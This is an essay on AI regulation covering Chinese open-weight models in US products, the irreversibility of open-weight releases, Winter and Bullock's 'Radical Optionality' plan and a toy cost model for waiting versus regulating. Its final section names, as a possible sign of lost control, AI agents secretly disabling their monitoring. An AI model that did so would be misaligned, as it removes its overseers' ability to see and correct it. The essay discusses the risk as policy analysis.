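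Some companies already use Chinese AI models heavily. Airbnb's customer service assistant, which handles roughly 80,000 interactions a day, runs on customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to the report, as described in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on one from the Beijing company Moonshot AI and disclosed this after the release (Semafor, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*).

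It is less clear how long removal would take. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, says the chairs warned that it would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. In the foreword, however, the chairs use those figures for the general pattern, which they illustrate with phone equipment and drones. They say that replacing an AI model "can take months of work", but that finding all its descendants is far harder than finding a piece of equipment, because people can download, adapt and rename a model and build it into other products.

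A single company could probably replace an AI model within months. The change requires no physical work on equipment, and Airbnb could test a rival model while the old one kept working. Replacing models across the whole economy could plausibly take years, mainly because nobody has a list of where they are. The chairs recommend an "AI bill of materials", a record of the models inside a product. This would be much cheaper to introduce now than after another few years of copying.

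The chairs' main concern is who made the models, so their report is only indirect evidence about AI regulation in general. A company told to stop using a Chinese model can usually buy an American one. If Congress made every capable model slower to arrive or more expensive, customers would have no alternative, and many would object. A hospital that had cut its office staff because AI agents handled its records would be a sympathetic witness against any law that might force it to stop using them. Future lawmakers may therefore find it fairly easy to ban one supplier and much harder to restrict what all suppliers sell.

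### Models that nobody can recall

By September 2026 anyone could download a model about as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release in April. An American frontier developer reported that the model, the newest open-weight release from the Chinese company Zhipu, could build complete cyberattack tools on its own at a comparable level. The chairs cite this finding and add that the US government's standards agency called the model the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. They also say that removing its safeguards would take only a few thousand dollars of computing.

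Anthropic's restraint therefore gave defenders about five months to fix their software before a comparable open-weight model appeared. That may have been very useful, but no law can now give them more time.

A government could still order websites to stop hosting such a model and forbid companies to use it, and most companies would obey. But criminals and foreign intelligence services would keep their copies. The later the law comes, the more its effect is limited to people who were unlikely to do harm.

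The chairs want the United States to build its own open-weight models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported in September that Congress was already advancing a bill to promote them. This could reduce dependence on Chinese companies, but nobody could withdraw an American open-weight model after its release either.

Companies in rival countries also build on each other's models. The American company Anysphere built on a Chinese model, and federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities. So even a closed model can help a competitor once customers can use it. If Congress later slowed American developers, Chinese developers would keep what they had learned, which would give opponents of the law a stronger argument than they have today.

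China might stop releasing its best models. In a July speech Xi Jinping called for openness but also for "security and controllability", and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that Beijing hasn't decided how to balance the two. Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported that some analysts thought the policy might be about to change. Stopping releases would prevent foreigners from getting future models, which would matter a great deal if those models were much more dangerous than today's, but it would not affect copies people already have.

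### What lawmakers could gain by waiting

Early laws can miss their target. California's AI bill SB 1047 had a cost threshold of $100 million. Within months of its veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. In 1992 Congress passed a law to regulate home taping, but the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost immediately. Both examples come from *Radical Optionality*, an April 2026 essay by the legal researchers Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock.

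Lawmakers who wait could learn which harms are real, use better methods for measuring dangerous abilities, rely on officials who understand AI, and get more support from voters. Some of these benefits would take work as well as time.

Governments don't automatically hear about harms when they happen. Australia's government learned of the Medicare breach about three months late, and California's reporting law may leave many near misses unreported. Finding out what caused a harm takes even more work. Steamboats exploded for years before anyone paid for the experiments that showed why.

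Measurement improves only if somebody pays people to work on it. Developers will fund some of this work because they want to know what their models can do, but they have less reason to fund tests that might stop a profitable release. Governments have trouble hiring people to run such tests because private companies can offer salaries many times higher. Winter and Bullock estimate that Britain's AI Security Institute gets roughly ten times as much government money as its American counterpart, and they think even Britain spends far too little.

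Public support has grown without any government programme. The industry may even have helped, since Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) observed that its political spending had made AI a more visible issue. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that anger over data centres helped shape key races. But a voter who worries about electricity bills doesn't necessarily want models tested for whether they can help make a virus. Politicians could satisfy that voter by blocking a data centre, without changing the rules on frontier models.

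Waiting tends to produce some evidence and some public pressure, but governments won't have reliable tests or skilled officials unless they start developing both well before they are needed.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock want governments to do this building now and put off heavy regulation until it is clearly needed. They assume that AI could transform society within ten years as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but that nobody knows which dangers it will bring. They also assume that a technology this important to the military will eventually need some government oversight, and that governments will take years to learn how to provide it. If these assumptions are right, a government that waits for certainty will start preparing too late.

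These are the main capacities they ask for:

| Capacity | Proposal | Who would mainly bear the cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information | Developers send sensitive test results and security details to a federal agency and publish the rest, with outside audits later | Taxpayers, with some cost to developers, especially for audits |
| Whistleblowing | Federal law protects employees who report serious dangers, even if nobody broke a law | Developers, through occasional lawsuits |
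| Testing | Congress gives the federal AI testing centre a permanent legal basis and more money, and the government subsidises independent testers | Taxpayers |
| Security | The government writes detailed voluntary standards against theft of models, and could make federal contractors follow them | Taxpayers, and developers that want contracts |
| Staff | Agencies offer better pay, hire faster and keep a reserve of outside experts for emergencies | Taxpayers |
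| Flexible law | Agencies, not legislatures, define "frontier model" and update the definition | The public, through less direct democratic control |
| State laws | Congress leaves them alone until it has decided on a federal approach | Developers that have to follow several laws |

They expect the burden on companies to be negligible. For example, a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send the government one email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order behind it.

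The "radical" part of Winter and Bullock's proposal is the budget. They think governments should be willing to spend an almost unlimited amount, because even a measure with only a 5% chance of helping with the most important invention in history would be worth its price. This is a good reason not to be stingy, but it doesn't help a government choose between measures, since almost any plausible idea would meet that standard. Training experts also takes time, however much governments spend. If only a few hundred people know how to test a frontier model, governments, companies and independent testers will have to share them.

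Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance AI will turn out to need strict rules. Strict rules would deprive society of 20 units of benefit, and lacking them when they are needed would do 100 units of harm. Imposing them today would then mean a loss of 20, compared with an expected loss of 30 from never imposing them, so imposing them today is the better of these two options.

A government that waits and prepares spends 2 on preparation. If the need arises, which has a 30% chance, the government either acts in time, with probability q, and pays 20 for the rules, or acts too late and suffers the harm of 100. Its expected cost is 2 + 0.3 × (20q + 100(1 − q)), or 32 − 24q. If q is 90%, the cost is 10.4, about half the cost of acting now. If q is 50%, waiting costs the same as acting now, and if q is lower, acting now is better.

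This assumes that rules written today would work. If half of them missed their target, acting now would have an expected loss of 35, and preparing would be better even if the government had little chance of acting in time. Disagreements about Winter and Bullock's plan may therefore be about how good early rules would be, how likely a government is to act in time, or both. Political influence, dependence and open-weight releases all make timely action less likely.

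### How the plan could fail

AI could advance faster than the government prepares. If the length of tasks that AI agents can complete keeps doubling every seven months, and the government needs four years to build a good testing centre, agents will be able to complete tasks more than 100 times as long by the time the centre is ready. The long preparation time is a reason to start immediately, as Winter and Bullock argue. But if the AI Futures Project is right that superintelligence will arrive by 2030 unless the government acts, even starting immediately may not be enough.

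Winter and Bullock's list would also give officials much more knowledge than power. They reassure readers who fear overregulation that its items "aren't weighty substantive authorities", meaning none would let an official stop a dangerous release. If testers found a serious danger in 2029, Congress would still have to pass a law, over opposition from richer companies and more dependent customers. Winter and Bullock note that Congress seldom passes laws, with only 27 bills becoming law in 2023.

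Winter and Bullock do mention one remedy, a conditional rule that takes effect only when a stated trigger occurs. For example, Congress could decide now that developers must delay any model that helps amateurs make a dangerous virus in an agreed test. The rule would burden companies only if a model met the trigger, and nobody would need to win a vote during a crisis. Congress would have to choose the trigger well, but it could let an agency revise the test. Such rules deserve a much larger place in the plan.

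Winter and Bullock's position has another weakness when it comes to open-weight models. They want to protect trained parameters from theft because the government loses its chance to control a stolen model. It loses the same chance when a developer publishes the parameters. But delaying publication would hold back some developers and researchers, which conflicts with Winter and Bullock's wish to leave innovation almost untouched. A government that wants to keep its options open would sometimes have to restrict irreversible steps now.

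The opposite danger is that officials abuse their power. Winter and Bullock deliberately left out broader emergency powers, although a loss of control over AI might require very fast action. They had watched the Pentagon punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation and concluded that officials could use such powers to pursue a vendetta as easily as to respond to an emergency.

But officials keep their old powers even if they are given no new ones. Two months after the essay appeared, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Winter and Bullock rely on Congress and the White House to supervise the agencies, but the White House can't be trusted to restrain itself. A safer design would give officials a narrow power to block a release for a few weeks, after which they would have to show their evidence to a court. Adding this power would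 increase the risk if officials never used their old ones, but they have already used them.

Political conditions have also changed quickly. In April, Winter and Bullock wrote that sweeping measures, such as a moratorium on building data centres, had no realistic chance of becoming law soon. Seven months later, voters rejected data centres almost everywhere they could vote on them. These local votes fall far short of a national moratorium, but they suggest that governments may come under pressure to regulate before they have prepared.

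### Three ways the period could end

In the best case, lawmakers write rules calmly, from evidence. Early signs would include a federal law that requires developers to report near misses, steady funding for government testers, and regulators who update a threshold before it becomes obsolete. A legislature that tightened a rule because of a test result, without waiting for an accident, would be especially encouraging. Some of what is needed exists, such as the EU's power to inspect models and New York's new AI office, but the United States still has no federal reporting law for frontier developers.

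Lawmakers might also do little until a disaster and then write rules in a hurry. The warning signs would be a growing list of near misses, bills that keep stalling, and officials who improvise with old powers because they lack suitable new ones. All three were present in the United States in 2026. A rushed law can still be useful if someone has prepared a good draft, as when Congress added a safety review for new drugs to an existing bill after the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths. Without such a draft, Congress might just ban whatever caused the disaster.

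The third possibility is that effective rules never arrive, because the industry has captured the government or people have lost control of the technology. Capture would probably look like legitimate government. Congress might override state laws without replacing them, auditors might approve every company they examined, or regulators might rely entirely on developers' own tests. A law could also protect companies from lawsuits while requiring little of them, as Section 230 does for internet platforms.

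Loss of control would have different signs. Investigators might keep finding that AI agents had disabled their monitoring months earlier, or be unable to tell which model had carried out an attack. Open-weight models might match the most dangerous abilities of closed ones within weeks. Voters can remove politicians who serve the industry, and the 2026 elections suggest they may want to, but they can't take back a published model. The time open-weight models take to match closed ones is therefore worth measuring for every dangerous ability. For hacking, it was recently about five months. If it shrinks while models grow more capable, governments will have less time to act on what they learn.
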